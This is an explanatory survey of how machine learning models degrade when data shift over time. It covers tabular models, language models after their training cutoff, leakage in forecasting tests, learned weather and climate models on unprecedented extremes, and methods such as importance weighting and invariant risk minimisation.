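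The loss also depends on the type of network. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained 21 image models on yearbook photographs up to a given year, tested them on all later periods, and repeated this for many cutoff years. The most accurate models were convolutional networks, which detect small local patterns. Their accuracy fell from about 93% on the latest training period to 79% on later ones. The simplest network lost half as much, falling from 69% to 62%. Holzinger and Colletti warn that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust. The convolutional networks did lose more accuracy, but on average they were still well ahead in later years. Their lead disappeared only in the most distant years, when every model was close to guessing, so the warning matters most to people who will leave a model in use for decades.

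### Models that aged and models that didn't

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, give a better idea of how common ageing is, because a model's accuracy didn't have to drop for it to be included. They tested four standard models (a linear regression, a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network) on each of 32 datasets. The datasets covered next-day weather in Basel, waiting times at four outpatient clinics, departure delays at 15 American airports and the next-day prices of 11 stocks. Every model had to predict well at the start, with an R² between 0.7 and 0.9.

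For each of the 128 combinations, the team simulated 20,000 launches. For each one, they picked a random date, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model on data from some number of days later. The ratio of the later mean squared error to the error at the time of training stays near 1 if the model doesn't age and reaches 2 when the squared error has doubled.

The team found degradation in 91% of the combinations. In some cases the error rose slowly. In others a model was accurate for about a year and then failed abruptly, with no visible change in the data to explain the timing. Some models kept a reasonable median error while the gap between their better and worse results widened, which a developer who monitors only the median would miss. The errors of models predicting flight delays and waiting times rose and fell every 365 days, although the raw records showed no seasonal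 pattern and the models usually predicted less than an hour ahead. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had higher and more regular error peaks than one trained on a full year.

The 91% includes both mild and severe cases. It is also based on fewer than 128 independent histories, since a bad winter or a market fall affects many airports or stocks at once. But the team excluded datasets with abrupt changes, so the figure provides little evidence about sudden breaks.

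Vela and colleagues conclude that ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data. Drift alone doesn't predict ageing, as they say, because on the same dataset one model stayed accurate while another degraded badly. But a fixed model's expected loss depends only on the model and the distribution, so it can't get worse unless the distribution changes. The team ruled out abrupt changes in the predicted quantity, but its relation to the inputs could still have changed. In their linear models of waiting time, for example, a higher average age among the waiting patients could raise the prediction, lower it or make no difference, depending on when the team trained the model. Inputs that carry overlapping information can also produce such differences, but a changing relation is a plausible cause. *Feature-aware Modulation for Learning from Temporal Tabular Data* (2025) also describes changes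 over time in tabular data as mostly concept shifts, which are changes in this relation.

Some models stayed accurate for years. One model of patient traffic and one of the weather had almost the same error throughout, despite a downward trend and some extreme values in the patient data and strong seasons in the weather data. On one dataset, the linear regression stayed accurate while the neural network, trained on the same records, became far less accurate after a year. Where models stayed accurate, the relation between recent values and the next one probably remained stable. Today's temperature is a good guide to tomorrow's in any year, and a full year of training data includes every season. The land-use models in Wild-Time lost only 4 points, perhaps because many kinds of site look much the same from above a few years later, though their test period was also only two years long.

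Holzinger and Colletti found similar stability in text. Their models sorted research papers from 2000 to 2025 into seven subjects, and most lost only about 3 points of AUC (on a 100-point scale) on later papers. The models in Wild-Time had to choose among 172 narrower categories from the title alone, and the vocabulary of broad subjects probably changes less. Holzinger and Colletti credit RoBERTa, the pretrained language model that turned the papers into numbers, because it had already learned the vocabulary. But RoBERTa dates from 2019, so a classifier trained on papers up to 2010 relied on a model that had learned from text written during part of the test period.

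### When the ranking changes

A later test period can also change which model looks best. Rubachev and colleagues assembled eight timestamped industry datasets for tasks such as predicting loan defaults, house prices and the time a restaurant needs to cook an order. They compared four models on three time-ordered splits and three random splits of the same size. On six of the eight datasets, XGBoost, a popular program for boosted trees, had a smaller lead over the neural networks on the time-ordered splits than on the random ones. TabR, which looks up similar past cases to help predict a new one, beat a plain neural network on random splits of the restaurant data and of an insurance dataset, but came slightly behind it on both in the main time-ordered test. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that looking up old cases helps less when conditions have changed.

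In *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, Cai and Ye (2025) traced part of this to the choice of validation data, which developers use to compare settings and decide when to stop training. Rubachev's team used the latest records before the test period for validation, so the models never learned from them. Cai and Ye kept the later test period but chose the validation data at random, which let the models train on some of those records. Results improved, most of all for models that look up past cases, and the ranking of models moved back towards the usual one. Random selection also made the results less stable. Cai and Ye got similar accuracy with more stability from a date-based scheme that keeps the newest records for training.

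Comparing a benchmark that uses random splits with another that splits by date can confuse the effect of time with the effect of dataset size. Rubachev and colleagues avoided this by splitting the same records both ways. *Beyond IID* tested tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables and can make predictions for a new one without further training. These models trailed older methods on time-ordered tasks. But 57% of the time-ordered datasets had more than 100,000 rows, compared with 8% of the others, and after allowing for size, time order made no significant difference. Several of the benchmark's creators also develop such models, so an independent check would be welcome.

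### Language models after the cutoff

A language model learns to predict the next word from a huge collection of text, and its training cutoff is the date when that collection ends. The collection's coverage of the final months is usually incomplete, because people go on writing about an event for years. Most users ask their questions after the cutoff, often long after.

*Mind the Gap* (2021), by Angeliki Lazaridou and colleagues, was an early study of this problem. It argues that text is a time series, so researchers should train language models on earlier text and test them on later text, instead of mixing the two periods. According to Yao and colleagues, the models were worse at predicting text from after their training period, and their performance fell further as time passed.

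Madaan and colleagues measured a similar loss on news articles. They compared a model trained once, in January 2012, with one that received new articles every month. Perplexity, the usual score for language models, is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among at each step, so lower is better. On articles from later months, the old model's perplexity was about 30% higher. This means the probability it gave the correct next word was about 23% lower on average (a geometric average), since 1/1.3 is 0.77. The models had at most 770 million parameters, far fewer than today's largest models, so the percentage may not apply to those. *TiC-LM* (2025) provides a web-scale benchmark for continuing a language model's training over time.

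Even careful studies can use data from the future period they are trying to predict. Madaan and colleagues point out that an earlier method, Time Vectors, seemed to extrapolate language models successfully, but its developers had used unlabelled text from the target period and chosen their settings on labelled examples from it. Madaan's team did neither, and their own extrapolation failed.

Benchmarks published before the cutoff cause a related problem, because their questions and answers may both be in the training text. Hoeffding's guarantee doesn't cover a model that has memorised the answers, because the guarantee requires a test set that played no part in producing the model. Developers therefore prefer questions written after the cutoff, or date each question so that users can compare scores on questions from before and after the cutoff.

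A lower score on the newer questions can have several causes. The model may lack facts, such as who won an election held after the cutoff. Words may have changed meaning. Yao and colleagues note that "neural network attack" once appeared mainly in computer security papers and later became more common in machine learning papers. Or contamination may have inflated the model's score on the older questions.

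Suppose a model scores 80% on an old exam and 65% on a new one of equal difficulty. A fifth of the old questions were in its training text, and it gets all of those right and 75% of the others. This contamination raised its old score from 75% to 80%, which accounts for 5 of the 15 lost points. In the new exam, 10% of the questions need facts from after the training cutoff, and the model gets 15% of those right instead of 75%, which lowers its score by 6 points. Another 8% depend on relations that have changed, and it gets 25% of those right, which lowers its score by the remaining 4.

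A tester can only estimate this breakdown. New questions about old facts show how the model does without contamination, provided the new questions are about as hard as the original ones. Supplying the missing facts with each question shows how much of the loss comes from not having them. Any remaining loss may come from changed relations or from harder questions. The distinction matters because a user can supply missing facts but can't restore accuracy that came from memorised answers.

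### Forecasting events that have already happened

Some researchers have claimed that language models forecast events at least as well as people. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) urge caution about these claims, both because information from after the event can leak into the test in many ways and because a good test result may not carry over to real forecasting.

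Testing a model on past events gives results within hours because the outcomes are already known, but information about those outcomes can leak into the test. The most obvious leak occurs when the training data includes material from after the event. Choosing events after the training cutoff prevents this, but other leaks remain. Developers often let a model search the web for background and restrict it to pages dated before the event. However, a page can keep its original date after someone updates it, and a search engine may rank pages partly by what later turned out to be important.

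The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Someone who writes questions in 2026 about events of 2025 will think of things that made the news. They are more likely to ask "Will the minister resign by June?" if the minister did resign. A model can then score well by guessing that unusual things happened, but this would lower its score on questions written in advance.

A little leakage is enough to distort a comparison. Forecasters often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a probability of 70% to events that happen 70% of the time scores 0.21. If leakage gives the same forecaster the answer to one question in five, the score falls to 0.168. That 20% improvement involves no additional skill, but it would look like skill in a comparison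 with people who made their forecasts before the event.

Questions about future events avoid these leaks. The tester publishes the questions, records each forecast with its date, and waits for the outcomes. No text contains the outcome yet, so the model can't have learned it or looked it up. People can answer the same questions at the same time, so the model can be compared fairly with them.

The tester has to wait for the answers, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. Counting the questions can also overestimate the evidence, because one war or recession can settle many of them at once. If a tester writes 500 questions in one month and the forecast errors on any two have a correlation of 0.05, then by the earlier formula for correlated records, they provide about as much evidence as 19 independent questions.

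## Do learned weather models work in conditions absent from their records?

Weather forecasters issue forecasts all year and find out within days whether each one was right. They also have decades of detailed records and know the physics that governs the atmosphere. Few other users of machine learning have all these advantages, so weather is a good place to see how far a test score can be trusted. Learned weather models do very well in the years just after their training data end. They have done worse on cyclones stronger than any in the training data, and when the whole climate is warmer or colder.

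### Forty years of weather

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves equations for the flow of air, heat and moisture between them. A learned model replaces most or all of these equations with a neural network. It is usually trained on ERA5, a reanalysis made at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). To make a reanalysis, scientists run a physics-based model through past decades and keep correcting it with the observations of the time. This gives a complete and physically consistent reconstruction of past weather, even where nobody took measurements.

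FourCastNet, an early learned model, describes the state of the atmosphere at time t by 20 variables at every point of a global grid, or about 20 million numbers. Call this state x(t). The network M predicts the state six hours later:

x(t + 6 hours) = M(x(t), θ),

where θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers. During training, developers adjust θ to bring the predictions closer to the reanalysis. In many such models, they do this by minimising the mean squared error. To forecast ten days ahead, they feed the network's output back in as its next input, 40 times in a row. The training years, 1979 to 2015, supply about 54,000 states.

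Developers then test the model on later years, using the time-ordered split from the previous section. Learned weather models have done very well on this test. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared three of them with HRES, ECMWF's detailed physics-based forecast, over all of 2020. GraphCast from Google DeepMind and Fuxi from a team in Shanghai predicted temperature better than HRES at most lead times (the time between issuing a forecast and the moment it describes). Huawei's Pangu-Weather did not, but all three models predicted wind better than HRES at nearly all lead times.

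ECMWF now runs its own learned model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based one. According to ECMWF's *Newsletter #187*, a single-forecast version went into operation in February 2025, and a version that gives an ensemble, a set of forecasts whose spread indicates the uncertainty, followed in July. The newsletter adds that machine learning forecasts lead on many measures and change less from one forecast to the next. ECMWF's *Newsletter #185* reports improvements of up to 25% over the physics-based ensemble, though forecasts for higher in the atmosphere got worse. A researcher told Tandon (2026), in *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, that some other major forecasting centres also use learned models alongside conventional ones.

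### Why a later year is mostly familiar

A model trained on four decades of weather meets few new conditions in a new year. Zhang and colleagues counted 162,751 heat records in 2020, where a record is any temperature above the highest value for that place and calendar month in the 1979–2017 reanalysis. They checked 244,450 grid cells on land twice a day, so records made up only about one in 1,100 of the values. If a model's typical error were three times as large on those values as on the rest, its mean squared error over the whole year would rise by less than 1%. An average score for 2020 therefore gives almost no information about how well a model predicts record heat.

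Each forecast also starts from an up-to-date estimate of the atmosphere, which includes any warming that has already happened, so the model only has to predict changes over the next few days. Developers can also retrain the model with newer data. ECMWF trained version 2 of its ensemble model on reanalysis from 1979 to 2022, then adjusted it using operational data up to 2024.

Changes to the system that supplies a weather model's starting data can also produce inputs unlike those in training. Slides by ECMWF (2026) describe "Rain Pox", the staff's name for an episode in which AIFS forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system. ECMWF had updated its physics-based system, which changed the starting soil moisture values that AIFS received for each forecast. Rain wets soil, but AIFS had learned an unphysical relationship between the two, so the changed values produced false rain. ECMWF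 corrected the soil values and retrained the model with less weight on predicting soil moisture, which also improved its scores slightly. Years of good test results hadn't exposed the fault because the old soil values fitted the relationship the model had learned.

### Removing the strongest cyclones

When a weather model correctly predicts an extreme event, scientists usually can't tell whether it did so because it has learned the physics or because its training data contain similar events. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, separated these explanations by removing the similar events from the training data. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record.

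Meteorologists rank hurricanes and other tropical cyclones from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres. The team removed every training state in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa). This cut a quarter of the data and roughly amounted to removing all cyclones of Category 3 and above. The team made four other training sets for comparison and trained FourCastNet five times on each of the five sets, from different random starts. Each of the 25 models took about a week to train on four specialised processors.

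The test used 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in the reanalysis fell below 970 hPa, the team's threshold for Category 5.

| Data removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| None | Fairly good, with cyclones somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| Strong cyclones everywhere | Pressure barely falls below 980 hPa |
| Strong cyclones in the Western Pacific only | Many in that basin fall well below 970 hPa |
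| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic only | Many in that basin fall well below 970 hPa |

The model failed to predict that Hurricane Lee would reach Category 5 in 2023 when its training data contained no strong cyclones. The team made 255 forecasts of Lee with each version of the training data. When the model was trained on the full data, nearly all the forecasts reached Category 5, about a day late. When it was trained without strong cyclones, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first and then recovering slowly, and Lee's predicted pressure never fell below 980 hPa in five days. An emergency planner using those forecasts would have prepared for a Category 3 storm, with no sign that they were wrong. Across all 20 cyclones, when the team started forecasts after a storm had already passed the 988 hPa threshold, the model predicted that the storm would weaken towards the range of its training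 data.

The quantity of data can't explain this, since removing a random quarter of it made little difference. The model needed examples with the same dynamics as tropical cyclones, which run on heat released by condensing water. The training data still contained plenty of storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but those draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air.

Removing strong cyclones from only one ocean basin hurt the model's forecasts much less. For three of the 13 Western Pacific storms, the model trained without that basin's strong cyclones did about as well as the one trained on the full data. Some of its remaining disadvantage may be due to seeing fewer strong cyclones overall, since about half of those in the data were in the Western Pacific. Sun and colleagues found the result surprising because the inputs implicitly contain location. The model could therefore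 have tied strong cyclones to the Atlantic, as the forest model tied biomass to particular places in central Africa, but it mostly didn't.

So a new intensity was much harder for FourCastNet than a new place. But the Western Pacific was only partly new. The training data left out its strong cyclones but still included its ordinary weather, its weaker cyclones, and strong cyclones from other regions. A region with no records at all would be a harder test.

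In April 2024, Dubai had about twice as much rain as the highest amount for the region in the training data, yet GraphCast and AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead, according to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026). Rain that breaks a local record may be ordinary elsewhere, and a model trained on the whole planet can learn from those places. The paper cites later work by Sun, which calls this effect "translocation".

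The experiment covers one type of storm and one older model. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to have the same limit because they learn in much the same way, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with one. The usual tests did not reveal the difference between the models trained with and without strong cyclones. Both had similar scores on global weather, tropical weather and weaker cyclones, and they predicted the storms' paths about equally well.

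### Record heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues compared the models, without retraining any, on only the records set in 2020. They used all the heat, cold and wind records from that year, including 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. On these records the ranking reversed, and HRES had smaller errors than GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi at nearly all lead times. Its advantage was largest for forecasts a few days ahead or less. Records from 2018 gave the same result.

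The learned models forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm, and they forecast too few records overall. Their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather exceeded the old record. HRES's errors grew mildly with that margin for heat and wind, and hardly at all for cold. Zhang and colleagues compare the pattern in the learned models' errors to a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. They attribute it to the models' lack of physical equations, which continue to apply when the temperature passes an old record.

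Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) dispute this reading in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES simulates one possible course of the weather. On a day that turns out to be extreme, the average will usually be too mild, even if the model has all the information it could have.

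A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the temperature at one location has a standard deviation of 4°C around its normal value. A physical simulation has the same spread and a correlation of 0.9 with the real temperature. The forecast with the lowest mean squared error then multiplies the simulation's departure from normal by 0.9. If the temperatures follow bell curves, the results are as follows.

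| Forecast | Typical error, all days | Average forecast when the real departure is 12°C | Typical error on those days |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulation itself | 1.79°C | 10.8°C | 2.1°C |
| The simulation times 0.9 | 1.74°C | 9.7°C | 2.8°C |

Both forecasts contain the same information. The scaled one is better on average but clearly worse on extreme days, and its shortfall grows linearly with the size of the extreme. So the pattern Zhang and colleagues found doesn't by itself prove that a cap exists.

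The researchers anticipated part of this objection. Scoring forecasts only on days with extremes favors a model that forecasts extremes too often, so they also compared HRES and GraphCast using only the cases in which both had forecast a record. HRES did better again. In the calculation above, the scaled forecast would do better in that comparison, so averaging probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

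Wessel and colleagues avoided the problem by comparing ensembles with ensembles. They compared forecasts of 2022 land temperatures from two newer learned models, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, with those from ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For the probability of record heat three days ahead, the learned models' Brier scores were 24% and 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext2 and 11% to 21% for WeatherGen. Forecasting centres usually correct the raw ensemble statistically before they use it. That correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to about the same level as the learned models', but the learned models still had better Brier scores.

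The size of the learned models' lead on records depends on which data are treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the starting states of HRES, on which developers had fine-tuned both learned models. Those states and ERA5, another reconstruction of the weather, disagree about most of the heat records for 2022. The HRES states contain 795,818 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. The physics-based ensemble sometimes beat the learned models on records when scored against ERA5. The learned models led again, by 7% to 19%, when scored against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations.

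Zhang and colleagues expected newer ensemble models to have similar trouble with records because they were trained on the same data. For heat, this looks wrong, at least in 2022. Wessel and colleagues note that their results don't rule out limits on extrapolation. Heat records are local, and a temperature that London has never reached is common in southern Spain, so most of these records may not have required the models to go beyond their global training data.

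*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested three learned ensemble models on 178 cyclones. In the paper's main comparison for 2025, which covered 41 cyclones, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext2, located about 90% of the storms better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. But FGN underestimated their strongest winds, and the physics-based ensemble stayed closer to the reference. ERA5 itself understates the winds of tropical cyclones, and the learned models' intensities stayed close to ERA5's, so the error may not be a failure of extrapolation. The models' training data also included strong cyclones, so their success doesn't contradict Sun's experiment.

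### Starting from another climate

All these tests use weather from a climate close to that of the training data. In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and an early version of AIFS in three different climates. Each model made a ten-day forecast from every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The year 1955 was about 1.4°C colder than 2023. The states for 2049 came from a detailed physics-based climate simulation and were about 1.5°C warmer than 2023.

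The models made useful forecasts in all three years. Their typical errors were similar for 2023 and 2049 and somewhat larger for 1955, perhaps partly because the observations behind that year's reanalysis are sparser. Rackow and colleagues take these results as a sign that the processes driving weather over a few days don't change much with the climate.

But the forecasts also drifted. In forecasts for 2049, the global average temperature fell by 0.04°C a day in AIFS and 0.07°C a day in Pangu-Weather, towards the climate of the training data. In forecasts for 1955, it rose by 0.3°C over ten days in AIFS and GraphCast, again towards the training climate. Pangu-Weather cooled by 0.03°C a day in both 1955 and 2023, so only about 0.04°C of its daily cooling in 2049 seems to come from the warmer climate. GraphCast's global average for 2049 hardly changed, but only because two errors cancelled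 out, cooling over land and warming over the tropical oceans.

Missing inputs probably cause some of the drift. None of the three models had sea ice as an input. In the Weddell Sea off Antarctica, where the simulated ice has retreated by 2049, all three forecast that the air would cool strongly, as if the ice were still there. Soil moisture, which affects heatwaves, was missing too.

The "true" weather in the 2049 test came from a physics-based simulation, so a close match shows only that a learned model behaves like that simulation. AIFS and GraphCast had an advantage, since developers had fine-tuned both on data from the same family of physics-based models.

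### Running for decades

A drift of 0.04°C a day matters little in a ten-day forecast, but if it continued at that rate, it would erase the 1.5°C difference between 2049 and 2023 in less than six weeks. This is a serious problem for a climate emulator, a learned model used to simulate years or decades of climate with little computation.

Emulators avoid some of the drift because users supply part of the climate being simulated. ACE2, a leading emulator, takes six-hour steps like a weather model, but at every step it also receives the sea surface temperature, sea ice, carbon dioxide level and incoming sunlight. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) reports that ACE2's successor reproduced the observed global warming from 1940 to 2020 with an error of 0.05°C and ran stably for 1,000 simulated years, or about 1.5 million steps.

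Neither result tests the model in a new climate. The 1,000-year run repeated the same yearly conditions, so it shows that the model can run that long without errors building up and making it break down. The warming result relies on ocean temperatures that the user supplies, and the ocean covers most of the planet. The original ACE2, at least, had also trained on most of the period. *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025) gives its training years as 1940 to 1995, 2011 to 2019, and 2021 to 2022. It adds that ACE2 has no input for aerosols, fine particles in the air that also affect the climate, so a future change in aerosols could affect the model's predictions only through its other inputs.

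Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026), in *AIMIP Phase 1*, organised a common test for emulators trained on reanalysis. Each simulated the atmosphere from 1979 to 2024, given the historical sea surface temperatures. The emulators reproduced the historical climate about as well as a conventional model, although some underestimated the warming. Their predictions diverged when the organisers set conditions outside the historical range, for example by changing the sea surface temperature by the same amount everywhere (*Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, 2026).

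When models trained on the same history give clearly different answers for a warmer world, most of them must be wrong, and researchers can't tell which from their good historical scores. No observations of that world exist, so researchers can only compare the learned models with physics-based climate models, whose own projections are uncertain.

Carbon dioxide and sea surface temperature have risen together throughout the record, so an emulator can fit the past even if it attributes the effects of one to the other. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026) addresses this with an emulator trained on output from SHiELD, a physics-based model. A simulation can change one factor while holding the other fixed, which has never happened in the real climate.

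### Relative humidity

Developers can sometimes choose inputs that stay within their old range when the climate warms, such as relative humidity (how close the air is to saturation) instead of specific humidity (the mass of water vapour in a kilogram of air). Near sea level, a kilogram of air can hold about 20 grams of vapour at 25°C and about 25 grams at 29°C. If the air over a tropical ocean stays 80% saturated as it warms from 25°C to 29°C, its specific humidity rises from about 16 grams to 20, which may be more than any value in the training data.

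Relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of the maximum, is 80% in both cases. It is also more physically relevant, because clouds form when air becomes saturated. A network trained on relative humidity can apply what it learned at 80% and 100% to a warmer climate, while one trained on grams of vapour would have to extrapolate from 16 grams to 20.

*Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (2021) tested this idea on networks that estimate the effects of clouds and other processes too small for a climate model's grid. In simulations of a planet covered entirely by ocean, an ordinary network's squared error rose about tenfold when its developers applied it to the tropics of a warmer climate. They rewrote three inputs: humidity, temperature, and the heat that evaporating water carries up from the surface. With all three rewritten, the network's squared error came within about 25% of that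 of an ordinary network trained in the warm climate. Switching to relative humidity without changing the other two inputs gave only part of this improvement.

This gain is large and requires no data from the new climate, but it depends on knowing how saturation changes with temperature, which is textbook physics. Nobody has an equally reliable formula for how the meaning of a green field in July changes from county to county.

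### Simulated extremes and physical cores

Reweighting can't help with events missing from the training data, so developers would have to add examples. Sun's experiment is the best evidence that this could work, because the model forecast Category 5 storms fairly well whenever its training data included strong cyclones. But those cyclones came from the reanalysis, and artificial ones may be less useful. Sun and colleagues warn that no one has shown that generative models can produce realistic extremes beyond their training data. They are more hopeful about physics-based simulations that researchers steer towards rare events.

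Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, propose simulated storms as another source of training data. Hurricane Fiona moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, but they used a weather model to find small changes to its starting conditions that would have turned it towards the American coast. The altered storm followed a path like that of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They got similar results from four other hurricanes. Someone still has to show that a model trained on such storms forecasts real ones better.

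Sun's results give a reason to doubt that adding physical rules to a learned model would help it forecast unprecedented storms. In a real cyclone, the pressure gradient and the wind are nearly in balance. FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre. The version trained on the full data kept to the balance no better than the version trained without strong cyclones, though it forecast those cyclones far better. Enforcing the balance might therefore do little to improve forecasts of unprecedented storms.

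Some direct evidence supports combining a learned model with a physics-based one. For the July 2023 floods in North China, researchers ran WRF, a regional physics-based model, and took the weather at the edges of the region from Pangu-Weather, a learned model, instead of a conventional global forecast. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* reports that this extended useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5. Pangu-Weather supplied the large-scale flow, which learned models predict well, and WRF simulated the extreme rain. This evidence comes from only one flood, though, and Sun and colleagues say hybrid models should be tested on unprecedented cyclones before anyone assumes they can forecast them.

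## Which methods extend a model's reach, and what do they assume?

Developers who have no physical formula like the one for relative humidity can try more general methods, which use labelled data from several places, unlabelled data from the target, or outcomes as they arrive. Most of these methods don't require the training and target data to come from the same distribution, but they make another assumption about the target instead.

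### Weighting the old cases

Importance weighting, which gave the poor-soil county's error of 28% without a visit, can also train a model. With p(x) for the density of the inputs x in the training data and q(x) for their density in the target, each old case gets the weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x), and the developer chooses the rule that minimises

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) × (loss on case i).

Developers rarely know p and q, but they can estimate the ratio by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. Suppose they train it on equal numbers of images from each county. If the classifier assigns an old field an 80% probability of coming from the new county, that field gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. If the classifier can separate the counties perfectly, every old field gets a weight of 0, which leaves the model with no usable training data.

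Weighting therefore assumes that the old data include every kind of case found in the target. Even when they do, rare cases can make the estimate very imprecise. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw². In the poor-soil example, the 200 old fields have an effective sample size of about 128. If only four of the 200 had middling greenness, each would have a weight of 25, and the effective sample size would be about 16.

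Weighting also assumes covariate shift, so it fails in the example of the warm and cool valleys. The rule classifies every field with a greenness of 0.6 as maize. In the weighted old data, 90% of such fields are maize, so the estimated error is 10%, but the true error in the north is 54%. As with the area of applicability, the inputs alone would not reveal the mistake.

### Looking for stable relationships

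A developer with labelled data from several places can look for relationships that hold in all of them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposes this approach, using an imagined collection of animal photographs in which 80% of the cows from one country and 90% of those from another stand on green pasture. A network trained on all the pictures together may learn to recognise grass. Mixing the pictures also discards useful evidence that the link between cows and grass varies from country to country, while the shape of a cow does not.

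Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) keeps the data separated into environments, such as countries, years or instruments. A function Φ turns the inputs into features, and a predictor w turns the features into a prediction. With Rₑ for the error in environment e, the method looks for the Φ and w that

minimise Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w is the best predictor on the features Φ in every training environment.

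A feature such as grass fails this condition, because the best use of it differs between the two countries. The exact problem is very hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues use an approximation:

minimise Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(s·Φ) at s = 1)²].

Here Φ gives the prediction directly, and s scales it up or down. If a slightly larger or smaller s would reduce the error in some environment, the squared slope adds a penalty. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

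Their first example has one stable and one unstable input. It could describe a model that predicts a district's grain yield from its rainfall and the number of lorries leaving after the harvest, with all three measured as departures from normal. Rainfall has variance v. Yield equals rainfall plus noise, also of variance v, and the lorry count equals yield plus noise of variance 1. The two training districts have v = 10 and v = 20.

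The best prediction from both inputs gives rainfall a coefficient of 1/(v + 1) and lorries a coefficient of v/(v + 1). The lorry coefficient is 0.91 in one district and 0.95 in the other, so the condition rules this prediction out. The best prediction from rainfall alone has a coefficient of 1 in both districts.

Ordinary training on equal amounts of data from both districts gives rainfall a weight of 1/16 and the lorry count a weight of 15/16. The resulting model has a mean squared error of about 0.94, compared with 15 for rainfall alone, so it would do much better on any held-out test in those districts. Suppose that farmers in a third district, with v = 15, store much of their grain, and the variance of the noise in the lorry count rises to 100. The ordinary model's error there is about 88, while the rainfall model's is still 15.

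Arjovsky and colleagues also tested IRM on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The task was to tell low digits (0 to 4) from high ones (5 to 9). The researchers deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so the digit's shape matched the label 75% of the time. Colour matched the label in 80% of the pictures in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test pictures. With ordinary training, accuracy was 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test. With IRM, it was 70.8% on the training environments and 66.9% on the test, where a network given the digits in grey did only slightly better, at 73.0%.

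IRM assumes that some useful relationship is the same in every training environment and in the target, rather than that all the data come from one fixed distribution. Spelda and Stritecky describe this as assuming a mixture of distributions with a limit on how far they can shift. This assumption can fail for the maize rule. If greenness is the only input and its meaning changes from county to county, there may be no stable relationship for IRM to find.

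Arjovsky and colleagues also accept that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect a predictor to work on inputs outside the range of all its training environments. They therefore assume that the stable relationship has a simple form, such as a straight line, that can extend beyond the data.

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) may also need data from many environments. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied a model in which some features have a fixed link with the label and others have a link that varies. In the linear case, with unlimited data from each environment, IRM finds the right predictor if there are more environments than varying features. A developer with 1,000 varying features, for example, would need data from more than 1,000 regions. With fewer environments, IRM relies on the varying features, and a predictor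 that uses only those can have a lower training error than the right one.

For nonlinear models, they proved that a predictor can almost satisfy the IRM objective and match the right predictor on nearly all the training data, yet behave like an ordinarily trained one once the target environment is different enough. If the varying links are reversed there, its accuracy is close to zero. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds a simple setting in which IRM selects an invariant predictor that generalises worse to new environments.

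### Comparisons with ordinary training

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared IRM and seven other specialised methods with ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation) under the same conditions. They trained 45,900 networks on seven image collections, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons, hiding one domain at a time. When they chose each method's settings using held-out data from the training domains, average accuracy on the hidden domains was 67.0% for ordinary training, 66.0% for IRM, and 67.2% for the best method. The 2021 version extended the comparison to 14 algorithms, and none beat ordinary training by more than a percentage point.

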